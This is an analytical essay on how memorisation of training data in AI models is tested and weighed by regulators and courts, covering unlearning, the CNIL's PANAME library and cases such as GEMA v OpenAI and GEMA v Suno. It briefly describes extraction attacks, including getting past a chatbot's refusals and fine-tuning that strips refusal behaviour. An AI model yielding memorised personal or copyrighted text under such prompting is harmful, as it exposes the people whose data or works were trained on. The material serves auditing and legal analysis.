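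A test that found nothing could have been misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary prompts made the model output training text once in 100,000 queries. A tester who sent 10,000 queries would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. At 150 times that rate, the same number of queries would have produced about 15 hits. The weights were the same in both cases. Training the model as an assistant had made the text less likely to come out in conversation but had not removed it from the weights.

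The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and OpenAI could block that attack. But Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when they recovered most of several books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet only after getting past its refusals. Testers who had accepted the first refusal would have reported that they could extract nothing. Experts' failure to extract much text from a model also played a part in *Kadrey v Meta*, a case brought by authors.

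### Open weights and further training

Since filters do not stop someone who has the weights, the EDPB also tells authorities to consider "unintended (re)use or disclosure of the model".

Many companies accept that the risk of extraction depends on the attacker's access to the model. CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarises the replies to a public consultation on whether the GDPR applies to AI models. Respondents said that attacks are harder when the attacker can only send queries, especially if the service does not reveal the model's probabilities, and that publishing the weights makes a model more vulnerable. They also said that comparing an older version of a model with a newer one can reveal what the developer added.

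People who download a model can also train it further, which may remove the learned behaviour that kept it from outputting memorised text. Some companies sell such training for models whose weights they keep secret. In the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, further training brought out some long passages that even Cooper accepts as real extraction. A developer that tests only the finished chatbot would not find these passages.

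Further training can also weaken a model's memory of its original training data, but it creates a risk that the model memorises the new data, according to respondents to the CNIL's consultation. A test that extracts nothing therefore applies only to the version tested. The CNIL, which has a tool for tracing how open models derive from one another, notes that people can modify a published model, specialise it with new data, combine it with others and publish it again. One model can therefore lead to many others, and the original developer cannot test them all in advance.

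### Has deleted data really gone?

If Müller asks a developer to erase her letter from a model, the most reliable method is to train the model again without it. The developer can then use the training records to prove that the new model never processed that copy of the letter. But retraining is rarely practical, and the new model may still learn the text from near-copies in the training data.

Developers have therefore looked for ways to adjust the finished weights so that a model no longer produces the unwanted text, which researchers call unlearning. Afterwards the developer prompts the model for the letter and reports success if it does not appear. This is another null result, and it does not show whether the adjustment removed the letter or only blocked the usual ways of reaching it. For instance, the edit that Nolte and colleagues made to the US president's surname failed on a related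 prompt.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a more demanding test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, trained them again on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be guessed from the facts used in the retraining. The models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining did not supply the answers, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

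In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, also from 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that deleted information can return without any attempt to recover it. People routinely quantise models, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, to run them on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods that try to preserve general abilities kept on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, and 83 per cent after quantisation to four bits per weight. These methods change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, both values round to 0.41.

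That result shows that quantisation can undo a deletion. Some companies in the CNIL's consultation listed quantisation among the ways to reduce the information in a model, which may be true for a model that nobody has altered. One respondent said that unlearning techniques were not yet mature.

Both studies used models much smaller than today's strongest, and newer methods may do better. Deeb and Roger's test also assumes that the attacker can train the model and already has some of the deleted facts. That is more realistic when the deleted material is a whole subject than when it is a single letter, because an attacker might not have any of the letter's other sentences.

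A developer needs something to compare the altered model with. The ideal would be the same model trained without the letter, but it is easier to measure the model's loss on similar letters from outside the training data. Suppose that loss is about 2.5 bits per token. If the loss on Müller's letter is 0.5 after the deletion, the letter is still in the model. If it is 12, the developer has pushed the model so far away from her text that anyone who measures the loss can tell that somebody asked for its removal. A real deletion should produce a loss close to 2.5, but the developer would have to check that it stays there after quantisation and further training.

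### What the CNIL asks developers to test

The CNIL's guidance on a model's status under the GDPR first appeared in French on 22 July 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*. Under the guidance, anyone who trains a model on personal data should analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model and keep the analysis for inspection.

The developer starts by checking for indicators that the model may have memorised personal data. Apart from rare and duplicated records, the CNIL lists precise identifying details such as names and addresses, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of training data, overfitting, and training without safeguards such as differential privacy. Successful attacks on similar models are also an indicator. Sometimes a single indicator is enough to require attack tests. The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' locations and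 medical histories. If few patients come from some areas, their records are rare, and an attacker might be able to work out from the model's scores whether one of them has cancer.

Tests are still needed when these indicators are absent. The CNIL applies the same reasoning to quick checks of generative models. A few well-chosen prompts may show that a model has memorised training data, but if they extract nothing, the model may still have memorised some.

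In most cases the developer then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. If an attack succeeds, the developer can either stop and assume that all the types of data in the training set are equally easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out which types are. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can then protect the model as if the medical reports were just as easy to extract, or run harder attacks to see whether they are.

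Under this procedure, one successful attack settles the model's status, and a developer can avoid further testing by assuming that data can be extracted. The procedure is less clear about when a developer with only negative results may stop testing. The CNIL says that the tests must cover the means reasonably likely to be used, and that their scope, frequency, quantity and quality must be appropriate to the state of the art. It sets no minimum number of queries or maximum extraction rate.

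Under the CNIL's second route out of the GDPR, a company can put a non-anonymous model inside a system that prevents extraction, for example by restricting access and altering the model's outputs. Using that system may then fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself does not. The system must stop even malicious users from reaching or reconstructing the model by reasonable means, and the company must test it with attacks. The CNIL recommends giving customers enough documentation to check that the system meets this standard. This route depends even more than the first on tests that extract nothing, because the company concedes that the weights still contain personal data.

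### PANAME and the NIST taxonomy

Many companies lack the expertise to run these attacks. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project to build a shared software library for testing how much a model reveals about its training data. It lists three obstacles for companies: a scattered academic literature, code written for experiments, and no standard way of programming the tests. The CNIL leads the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government unit for digital regulation, does most of the programming. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria guides the science.

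In early 2026 the partners invited organisations in the EU to try the library. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) describes three kinds of attack: membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to find the rest. For example, an attacker who knows someone's age, sex and postcode can try different incomes and see which makes the model most confident.

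The application form included a question about whether testers could supply "shadow models", another name for the reference models that attacks such as LiRA need. Few companies could afford to train several copies of a large language model, and the failure of weaker attacks is less convincing evidence that nothing can be extracted. The CNIL also warned that testing a model may itself count as processing personal data, since a successful attack recovers some. Participants had to ensure that nobody used the results to make decisions about individuals.

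The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson (2026), *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The software connects to the model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and produces the final report. It works with models behind an API and with GGUF, a file format often used for quantised models. Support for GGUF should make it easier to check whether a deletion survives quantisation.

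The partners say that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak. They plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027. Data Governance Signal reports no results for any particular model, so it is too early to say how many models would fail.

The EDPB cites a wider catalogue of attacks, a 2024 taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since updated it. The taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The privacy attacks it lists include data reconstruction, membership inference and "model extraction", which means copying the model, not its training data. Testers can use the taxonomy to find attacks they have missed, but it has no threshold for anonymity.

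### "Insignificant" does not mean impossible

Developers reply, correctly, that the law requires the likelihood of extraction by reasonable means to be insignificant, not zero. Testing can never prove that extraction is impossible, so requiring such proof would defeat every claim of anonymity that rests on tests. The dispute is over which means are reasonable and how small the likelihood has to be.

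In the CNIL consultation, respondents argued that attacks are expensive, require rare skills and sometimes need part of the training data. Some added that an attacker might find it easier to break into the training database. Of the 27 contributions, 17 came from private companies, and no contributor worked in information security.

The argument that extraction requires specialist skills is getting weaker. PANAME packages attacks so that companies without specialists can run them, and because it is open source, attackers can use it too. Attacks can also cost very little, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with Gemini.

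The argument that an attacker needs the training data is stronger for private people, because a stranger does not have Müller's letter. Still, Nasr and colleagues did not need the original texts to make ChatGPT produce them, and respondents to the consultation recognised that an attacker can check a result with a search engine or a phone call. Breaking into the database is the easier route only while the model is equally well protected, and once a developer publishes the weights, they are easier to reach than the database.

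A developer could make the argument more precise by stating how many attempts it considers reasonable. If an attacker makes a million attempts, the overall chance of success stays below 1 per cent as long as each attempt has less than about a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding. A model that has never seen a person's random ten-digit phone number easily meets that standard, because a blind guess has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right.

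No model could meet a requirement never to output a person's correct date of birth, however many guesses an attacker makes. So few dates are plausible for an adult that a million random guesses would include the right one about 34 times. The developer therefore has to show that the model is no better at producing the right date than a model that never saw the person's data, and that an attacker could not tell the right date from the wrong ones.

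The reply is strongest for a narrow model that only a few employees can use, particularly if the developer removed names and duplicates before training and tested the most exposed records. Both the EDPB and the CNIL accept that such a model may need less testing than a public one. The reply is weakest for a large language model trained on the open web and published with its weights, because anyone can attack it indefinitely, including with methods developed later.

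The CNIL says that a provider may not be liable if personal data leaks from a model it had judged anonymous, as long as its analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible, and it responded properly. The provider may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and in serious cases the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

Most advances in extraction are now likely to count as foreseeable. The CNIL tells providers to recheck their analysis regularly as attacks improve, and the EDPB, in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper. A developer that tested only against attacks from 2023 would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen better ones.

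## How have courts weighed evidence from model outputs?

Developers that call their models anonymous present tests that extracted nothing. Copyright claimants present outputs that match their works, and developers usually reply that the prompts caused the matches. Since mid-2025, courts in Germany, England and the United States have reached very different results on such evidence, partly because the parties asked them to decide very different questions.

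### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on all nine lyrics.

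GEMA's lawyers did the testing themselves. They asked ChatGPT simple questions in German, such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by the title, then asked for the chorus and the first two verses. Some chats used GPT-4, and others used custom assistants built on GPT-4o. The lawyers had set up each assistant as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. They had also switched off its web search, and the court found that the chatbot had not searched the web for any of the answers. The lawyers submitted one chat for each song, plus a further round of queries that also asked for guitar chords.

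The prompts told the model to act as an expert, which encouraged it to answer, but they gave it only the song titles. The model also could not access the web, so the lyrics had to come from its weights. This test isolates what the weights contain better than one whose prompt includes the opening of the text, although the outputs differed from the originals in places.

OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports its further argument that users are responsible for outputs because their prompts generate them. The Munich court rejected both arguments. It held that judges can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt, and that OpenAI was liable for what such prompts produced. The court accepted that a user who provokes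 an output might be responsible for it, but found GEMA's questions too simple to have provoked the outputs.

According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning is weaker for the shortest matches, some of which were only 15 to 25 words long, especially if they repeat a line. But GEMA's lawyers asked the model far too few questions for luck to be a likely explanation. The short matches may show only that the model memorised a famous chorus. That was enough for GEMA, since the court's order covers copying the lyrics "in whole or in part".

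Better measurements were possible. The parties did not dispute that researchers can judge whether an output is memorised from the model's certainty about the words it produces, even without knowing the training data. OpenAI's developer interface can return the probabilities of the tokens a model produces. An expert could use these to measure the model's certainty about each line, which a screenshot does not show.

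OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### GEMA v Suno

GEMA's second case was about music, and was against Suno, an American company whose service generates finished recordings from lyrics or descriptions that users type in. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained six songs that GEMA represents. The songs included the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", whose lyrics had been at issue in the OpenAI case.

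Again, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the recordings. It had copied them from YouTube, getting around a technical barrier against downloads, and had linked each one to information such as its title, genre and lyrics.

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, depending on the song, and submitted one output per song.

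Suno counted 3,779 prompts by GEMA and accused it of provoking the matches over several months. The court replied that only 338 of them concerned the six songs and that the others were irrelevant. It also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input and the weights, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same each time. This is correct, although repetition does raise the chance of getting a match at least once.

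#### Are the lyrics a clue to the tune?

Suno mainly attributed the similarity to the lyrics, arguing that their syllable count and stress pattern dictate much of a song's rhythm and melodic shape. The court accepted that a composer normally puts a stressed syllable on a stressed beat. But lyrics do not determine the pitch, chords, key or tempo, and the same text can become a slow ballad or a dance track.

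The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* calls the court's description of GEMA's prompts as "simple and open-ended" shaky, because GEMA had entered the complete lyrics. That objection would be decisive against a claim about the lyrics, since the model would only be repeating its prompt, but it is much weaker against a claim about the tune, because the prompt contained none of the notes.

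The lyrics do help in another way. Suno had linked lyrics to recordings in training, so entering the exact words resembles giving a language model the start of a known book. Suno came close to conceding this when it told the court that a model can learn strong links between rare details, such as particular lyrics, and the key, rhythm and other features of the works containing them, so that a prompt with those details leads to similar music. If the link is strong enough to reproduce the melody, it is hard to distinguish from memorisation.

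The court also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues that gave Suno's model nonsense lyrics imitating the sound, rhyme and rhythm of real ones. The model still produced music very close to the original songs. This supports Suno's point that the sound of the words matters, but a human composer given the same nonsense lyrics would be very unlikely to write the same tune.

#### Recognising a song in its output

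For "Atemlos", the court found that the output had the same speed and key as the original and followed its sequence of verse, pre-chorus, chorus and post-chorus with nearly the same melodies. The outputs for other songs matched less closely. In the output for "Rasputin", the chorus sounded like a second, lower voice beneath the original melody, and much of the accompaniment was missing. The output for "Daddy Cool" simplified the bass line and changed some of the chords.

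A loose match is more likely to occur by chance than a close one, especially when someone picks the best of many attempts. GEMA had 352 recordings to choose from, two for each of 176 prompts. There are 24 major and minor keys, so if each recording's key were random, about 15 of the 352 would be in the right key. A matching key is therefore almost worthless as evidence here. Long stretches of matching melody are much stronger evidence, because each additional matching note makes coincidence less plausible.

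The usual way to measure how much of the resemblance came from the lyrics in the prompt would be a control. A tester could take a song released after Suno trained the model, enter its lyrics and style 176 times, and compare the most similar output with the real song. If listeners recognised that song too, the lyrics would explain more of the resemblance than the court thought. The court did not mention such a test in its reasoning on memorisation. It relied on its own analysis of how much lyrics determine a tune, and on Suno not claiming that the matches were accidental. Suno could have run the control as easily as GEMA, and a favourable result would have been its best evidence.

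#### Why the court refused an expert

Suno asked the court to appoint an expert on whether the model stored the songs. The judges refused for several reasons. They regarded whether weights can be a copy as a legal question. Suno also wanted to prove that its model does not work like a large database, but the court had not assumed that it does. Suno further claimed that outputs cannot prove memorisation, but the court found that it had not dealt properly with the studies GEMA submitted and had not described another plausible way the outputs could have arisen.

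The judges also refused an expert on whether the songs were recognisable, because the legal test is what an average listener hears and they counted themselves as average listeners. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), they played all the recordings in court and used the sheet music the parties had submitted and private expert opinions from both sides.

The refusal is easier to defend on recognisability than on memorisation. An expert with access to the weights could have measured how probable the model makes each melody and run the control with unfamiliar songs. The court only compared six outputs with six originals. This probably makes no difference for songs copied as closely as "Atemlos", but it leaves more doubt about "Daddy Cool".

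Suno also argued that its parameters had too little capacity to store even 1 per cent of its training data. The court had a better reason for rejecting this argument, which it called irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that six songs were in the model. Suno's training set held millions of complete recordings, so a model that kept one in a thousand would still contain thousands of songs.

The court's answer to the complaint that GEMA had shown only one output per song is less convincing. It reasoned that the core of the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same probabilities, and that chance enters only when the software uses them to pick an output. That is true of every model, including one that was not trained on the song. What matters is how probable the output was, and a single output is weak evidence of that.

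#### What one hit in 176 attempts shows

Suppose that GEMA entered the "Atemlos" prompt until it got a recognisable copy and then stopped. The best estimate of the success rate per prompt, *p*, is 1/176, or about 0.6 per cent. The estimate is very rough, and a 95 per cent interval gives an idea of how rough:

- At the upper limit, 175 failures in a row would have had only a 2.5 per cent chance: (1 − *p*)^175 = 0.025, so *p* is about 2.1 per cent.
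- At the lower limit, a success within 176 prompts would have had only a 2.5 per cent chance: 1 − (1 − *p*)^176 = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.014 per cent.

The true rate could therefore be from about one in 7,000 to one in 50. The table gives the same calculation for all six songs.

| Song | Identical prompts | Estimated rate per prompt | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 71% |
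| "Rasputin" | 8 | 12.5% | 0.3% to 41% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 8.3% | 0.2% to 28% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 7.1% | 0.2% to 25% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 3.0% |
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 0.6% | 0.014% to 2.1% |

The intervals are so wide that nobody could say from these numbers whether the model reproduces "Rasputin" more readily than "Daddy Cool".

GEMA told the court that its other prompts had also produced infringing outputs and that it had chosen the most blatant one for each song. This does not fit the assumption that it stopped at the first hit. If GEMA's account is right, the true rates could be far higher than those in the table. Suno disputed the account, and GEMA never showed the court the other outputs for the six songs. The evidence therefore establishes at least one hit for each song, which supports the lower limits in the table but not the upper ones.

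Even a rate of 0.6 per cent would be high for a model that had not learned the tune. An ordinary customer could also make that many attempts. Suno's 10-dollar subscription covers 500 recordings a month, so the 352 recordings from 176 prompts would cost about 7 dollars. The free plan allows ten recordings a day, so they would take about five weeks.

#### How the court used the number

GEMA lost one of its claims, that the song had been made available to the public. In German copyright law, this means that people can get a work at a place and time of their choosing, as with a film on a streaming service. The court held that someone who may need up to 176 identical prompts to get the song cannot get it when they choose. GEMA had the burden of proof, and the outputs it had kept back might have shown that access was more reliable.

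GEMA won the same point under a broader right, communication to the public. The court considered Suno's 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024 sufficient, even if only one prompt in four or one in 176 gave a close copy. But those rates apply to people who enter the complete original lyrics, and the visitor count doesn't show how many do. If one visitor in a thousand tried this once with one of these songs, the roughly 2,200 prompts a month would yield about 13 copies at the "Atemlos" rate (one in 176) and about 550 at the "Mambo No. 5" rate (one in four). GEMA argued that users commonly enter existing lyrics, citing posts in online forums. Suno denied that this was normal use and said it now has a filter that blocks copyrighted lyrics.

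The court gave the number of attempts no weight in deciding whether the model contains the songs. It compared the weights to an MP3 file and to a type of JPEG in which the information is scattered through the file. It held that a copy exists if anyone can make the work perceptible with technical aids, even if this takes special knowledge or full access to the parameters. Under that rule, an expert who recovers a song from the weights with methods no customer could use has also found a copy. Under Wyczik's test of normal use, by contrast, the 176 prompts would be a serious problem for GEMA.

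The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and Suno could appeal.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich court's OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion do not store the photographs used to train it. The two rulings conflict less than PPC Land suggests in presenting them as two readings of the same technical question, because Getty did not ask the High Court to find that the weights held its photographs.

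Getty Images, a photo agency, originally sued Stability AI over the training of its model and over copies in the model's outputs. It dropped both claims during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom and because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty complained about. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing any of the works, as long as making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

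Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, holding that something that has never stored or reproduced a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. The parties effectively agreed that the weights did not contain Getty's pictures, so she was deciding what followed from that in law. She also accepted that an electronic object can in principle be an infringing copy, so a claimant with good evidence of memorisation might have had a better chance.

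Getty won a limited trade mark ruling because Stable Diffusion had generated some pictures with distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print across their photographs. A watermark in an output is good evidence that the developer trained on watermarked photographs. It does not show that any one photograph is in the weights, because a model can easily learn a watermark as a general pattern when it appears on many training images.

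The finding does not rule out that Stable Diffusion memorised some images. An early version of the same model produced the near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's picture, but Getty's case was not about that picture. Simmons & Simmons describe the outcomes as potentially very specific to the model, its training and the way it generates outputs. The Court of Appeal listed Getty's appeal for 10 November 2026.

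### Kadrey v Meta and Bartz v Anthropic

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on training AI models with books, but neither case included evidence like GEMA's.

In *Kadrey v Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its use of their books to train Llama. Experts used adversarial prompts, designed to extract training data, but recovered no more than about 50 words from any book. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the authors' text to matter, and granted Meta summary judgment on fair use.

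Only weeks earlier, Cooper and colleagues had reported that Llama 3.1 70B could produce almost the whole first Harry Potter book. This is compatible with the experts' findings because J.K. Rowling was not among the thirteen plaintiffs. The same study's low figure for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* agrees with those findings. The later finding that the model had memorised almost a third of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, is less favourable to Meta, although much of that text would be extremely unlikely to appear in the model's output in practice.

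The ruling is therefore evidence about particular books and particular prompts. It does not prove that Llama memorises no books, and the Harry Potter result does not prove that the experts in *Kadrey* were wrong.

The courts were also looking for different things. An exact match of 50 words would be strong evidence that the passage is in the weights, and the Munich court treated shorter matches as enough for infringement in the OpenAI case. Judge Chhabria was weighing fair use, where an important question is whether the outputs could replace the book in the market. A 50-word excerpt doesn't affect whether people buy a novel.

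Judge William Alsup had no infringing outputs to weigh in *Bartz v Anthropic* because the authors did not allege that any had reached a user. He accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the books and could recite them almost word for word, and noted that Anthropic used additional software to stop such text from reaching users. He still held that the training was fair use. He wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, the "Authors would have a different case".

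That assumption looked realistic after Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but no court tested that evidence in this case. According to SKW Schwarz, the dispute over Anthropic's pirated copies ended in a settlement of roughly $3,000 per book for about 482,000 books, which the court approved in July 2026.

Judge Alsup's reservation mattered in Munich. Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the Munich court applied American law to the training and decided the fair use question itself. It distinguished the two American cases because Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* adds that neither American case had established market harm, whereas the Munich court regarded Suno's service as a competitor that could replace the originals. The Munich court had similar outputs in evidence and the American judges did not,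 but it did not suggest that music models memorise their training data while language models do not.

### New York Times v OpenAI

The New York Times filed its December 2023 complaint with an exhibit of 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of Times articles, including one about the taxi trade. The newspaper had prompted the model with the opening of each article, much as in a discoverable extraction test.

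In February 2024, OpenAI replied that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples and had exploited a bug that OpenAI was fixing. It also objected that the prompts broke its terms of use and included parts of the articles, which it said ordinary users would not do.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, 100 examples from at least 20,000 attempts would be a success rate of at most 0.5 per cent. That would be a good reason to doubt that readers use ChatGPT as a free substitute for the newspaper, but a poor reason to doubt that the model had memorised the articles. A passage of several hundred words is far too long to appear by chance, even in 20 billion attempts. The argument about the prompts has similar limits, because the prompts contained the opening of an article but not the continuation.

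The number of attempts would matter more if the Times had searched automatically for any prompt that produced the desired text, but there is little to search through when the prompts are an article's own first sentences.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft to go ahead. At that stage he had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, so he did not decide how the Times had obtained its examples of model output.

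The parties then disputed evidence of what ordinary users see. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identify the users. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant and that the order would invade users' privacy. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The exhibit is evidence of what the model can produce when someone tries to extract Times text, while the logs are evidence of how often it produces that text in ordinary use. If experts searched all 20 million conversations and found no Times text, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one conversation in seven million contains any, provided that the sample is random and the search reliable. Such a result would help OpenAI on market harm, but it would not show that the articles are absent from the weights,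 because filters and chatbot training also reduce how much of the text users see, and few users type in the first paragraph of an old news story.

The conversations span the two years up to November 2024, so they cover several models and several versions of the filters. An average over the whole period could hide that one model readily reproduced articles until OpenAI changed it, so the experts would need to break the results down by model and date.

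### Like Company v Google

In Case C-250/25, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about Google's chatbot. One of Like Company's news websites had reported on a Hungarian singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarize the article, the chatbot gave a detailed answer that included information from it.

The Hungarian court asked four things:

1. whether showing text partly identical to a press article is communication to the public;
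2. whether training a language model involves reproduction;
3. if so, whether the EU exception for text and data mining covers it;
4. whether the provider is responsible for a reproduction when the user's prompt refers to the article.

This case offers the weakest evidence of memorisation among the European cases. The prompt pointed to a particular article on a particular website, and a chatbot connected to a search engine may just fetch the page. A summary also has no long exact passage that would rule out other explanations. The Court can answer the legal questions without settling whether the model memorised the article, because the Hungarian court decides the facts.

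The EU Court of Justice's answers in the Hungarian case matter most for the Munich cases. In both Munich cases, the judges declined to refer questions to the Court because they considered the law clear enough. But their OpenAI judgment mentioned the Hungarian case, which the European Audiovisual Observatory expected to clarify the same points. An Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court, was due to give an opinion on 3 September 2026. The Court's ruling will bind the German appeal courts on what counts as reproduction and how far the mining exception extends. The appeal courts would still have to decide from GEMA's recordings whether six songs are in Suno's model.

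## What do rules of evidence require of these tests?

The appeal judges in GEMA's case against OpenAI will have to decide what standard of proof applies, meaning how sure they must be before they accept that lyrics are in a model. The standard applies to questions of fact, such as whether a developer trained on a text or whether someone can retrieve it from the weights, but not to questions of law, such as whether retrievable text counts as a copy. A party also doesn't have to prove what the other side admits, so GEMA needed no test to show that OpenAI and Suno had trained on its songs.

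### How sure a court has to be

In an English civil case, the claimant has to prove a fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. US civil courts apply the same standard under the name "preponderance of the evidence". A court treats a fact as fully established even if the evidence only just meets the standard. For example, a novelist who persuades the judge that there is a 55 per cent chance that a developer used the book has proved use, but a 45 per cent chance is not enough.

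German courts are stricter. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges decide according to their free conviction whether an allegation is true, after considering the hearings and all the evidence. The Federal Court of Justice explained this standard in 1970, in the case of a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, the last tsar's youngest daughter. Judges do not need absolute certainty, but they need a degree of certainty that is sufficient for practical life and silences their doubts without completely excluding them. The court gave no percentage, but 55 per cent would clearly fall short. Evidence that a developer used a novel could therefore be sufficient in London or New York but not in Munich.

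German law makes up for some of this when a claimant presents concrete signs of something that only the opponent can check. The opponent then has to respond in detail, or the court may treat the allegation as admitted. Under the GDPR, the controller has the burden of demonstrating compliance from the start.

### The Daubert factors

US federal judges also decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable, and suggested four things to consider:

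- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for carrying it out;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

No single factor decides whether a test is admissible. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that an expert's testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had left such questions to the jury, so a 2023 amendment clarified that the party offering the expert must show reliability by a preponderance of the evidence. A test must therefore qualify as a reliable method and then also prove the fact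 at issue.

#### Extraction

An extraction claim is easy to test. The opposing party can enter the same prompt, and anyone can run the same procedure on a book published after training. If the weights are open, an expert can calculate the exact probability that the model generates the passage.

The error rate depends on the length of the matching text. The chance of a coincidental match is negligible for fifty tokens of distinctive prose but not for a date of birth. A judge should also ask about the error rate of the whole procedure, which includes mistakes such as leaving web search on. Few studies have measured that rate.

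The error rate is much higher for an expert who reports finding nothing, because extraction often misses memorised text. Rule 702 applies to a developer's experts too. In *Kadrey v Meta*, the experts' result supported a conclusion about what their prompts could extract from Llama. To testify that Llama had not memorised the books, an expert would have needed a reliable method for finding memorised text that prompts miss.

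The basic method has been peer reviewed. The GPT-2 study appeared at a major security conference in 2021, and many other studies have followed. Measurements of whole books are newer and come largely from one group of collaborators.

Scientists generally accept that if a model reproduces a long passage word for word, and the passage was not in the prompt, the model was trained on that wording in some form. Even Zhang and colleagues, who sharply criticize the use of membership inference as proof, exempt such passages from their criticism. Scientists have not reached similar agreement about counting many short matches, as Cooper's dispute with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows.

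#### Membership inference

Outsiders can test membership inference only on models whose training data is public.

The error rate is the main difficulty, because a rate measured on an open model such as OLMo 2 does not apply to a model with secret training data. A developer's lawyers would probably cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

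Many peer-reviewed papers describe these attacks, but some report results on benchmarks where Das and colleagues outperformed the attacks without querying a model. Publication is therefore weak evidence that an attack works. Researchers accept membership inference as a way for developers to audit their own models, but many dispute that it can prove what someone else's model was trained on.

A judge who applied these factors carefully would probably admit a long extracted passage and exclude an ordinary membership score for a closed model. A planted canary should be treated differently from such a score because its error rate can be proven.

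Some US states still use an older test based only on general acceptance. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed two state cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which judges found no general acceptance of evidence produced with AI. *Puloka* concerned a video that a party had enhanced with AI. In *Weber*, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a calculation of damages, and the judge entered the same question several times and got different figures. Chatbot transcripts in a copyright case raise the same concern about repeatability, but there the claimant relies only on the output matching an existing text, not on the chatbot being right.

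### Proposed Rule 707

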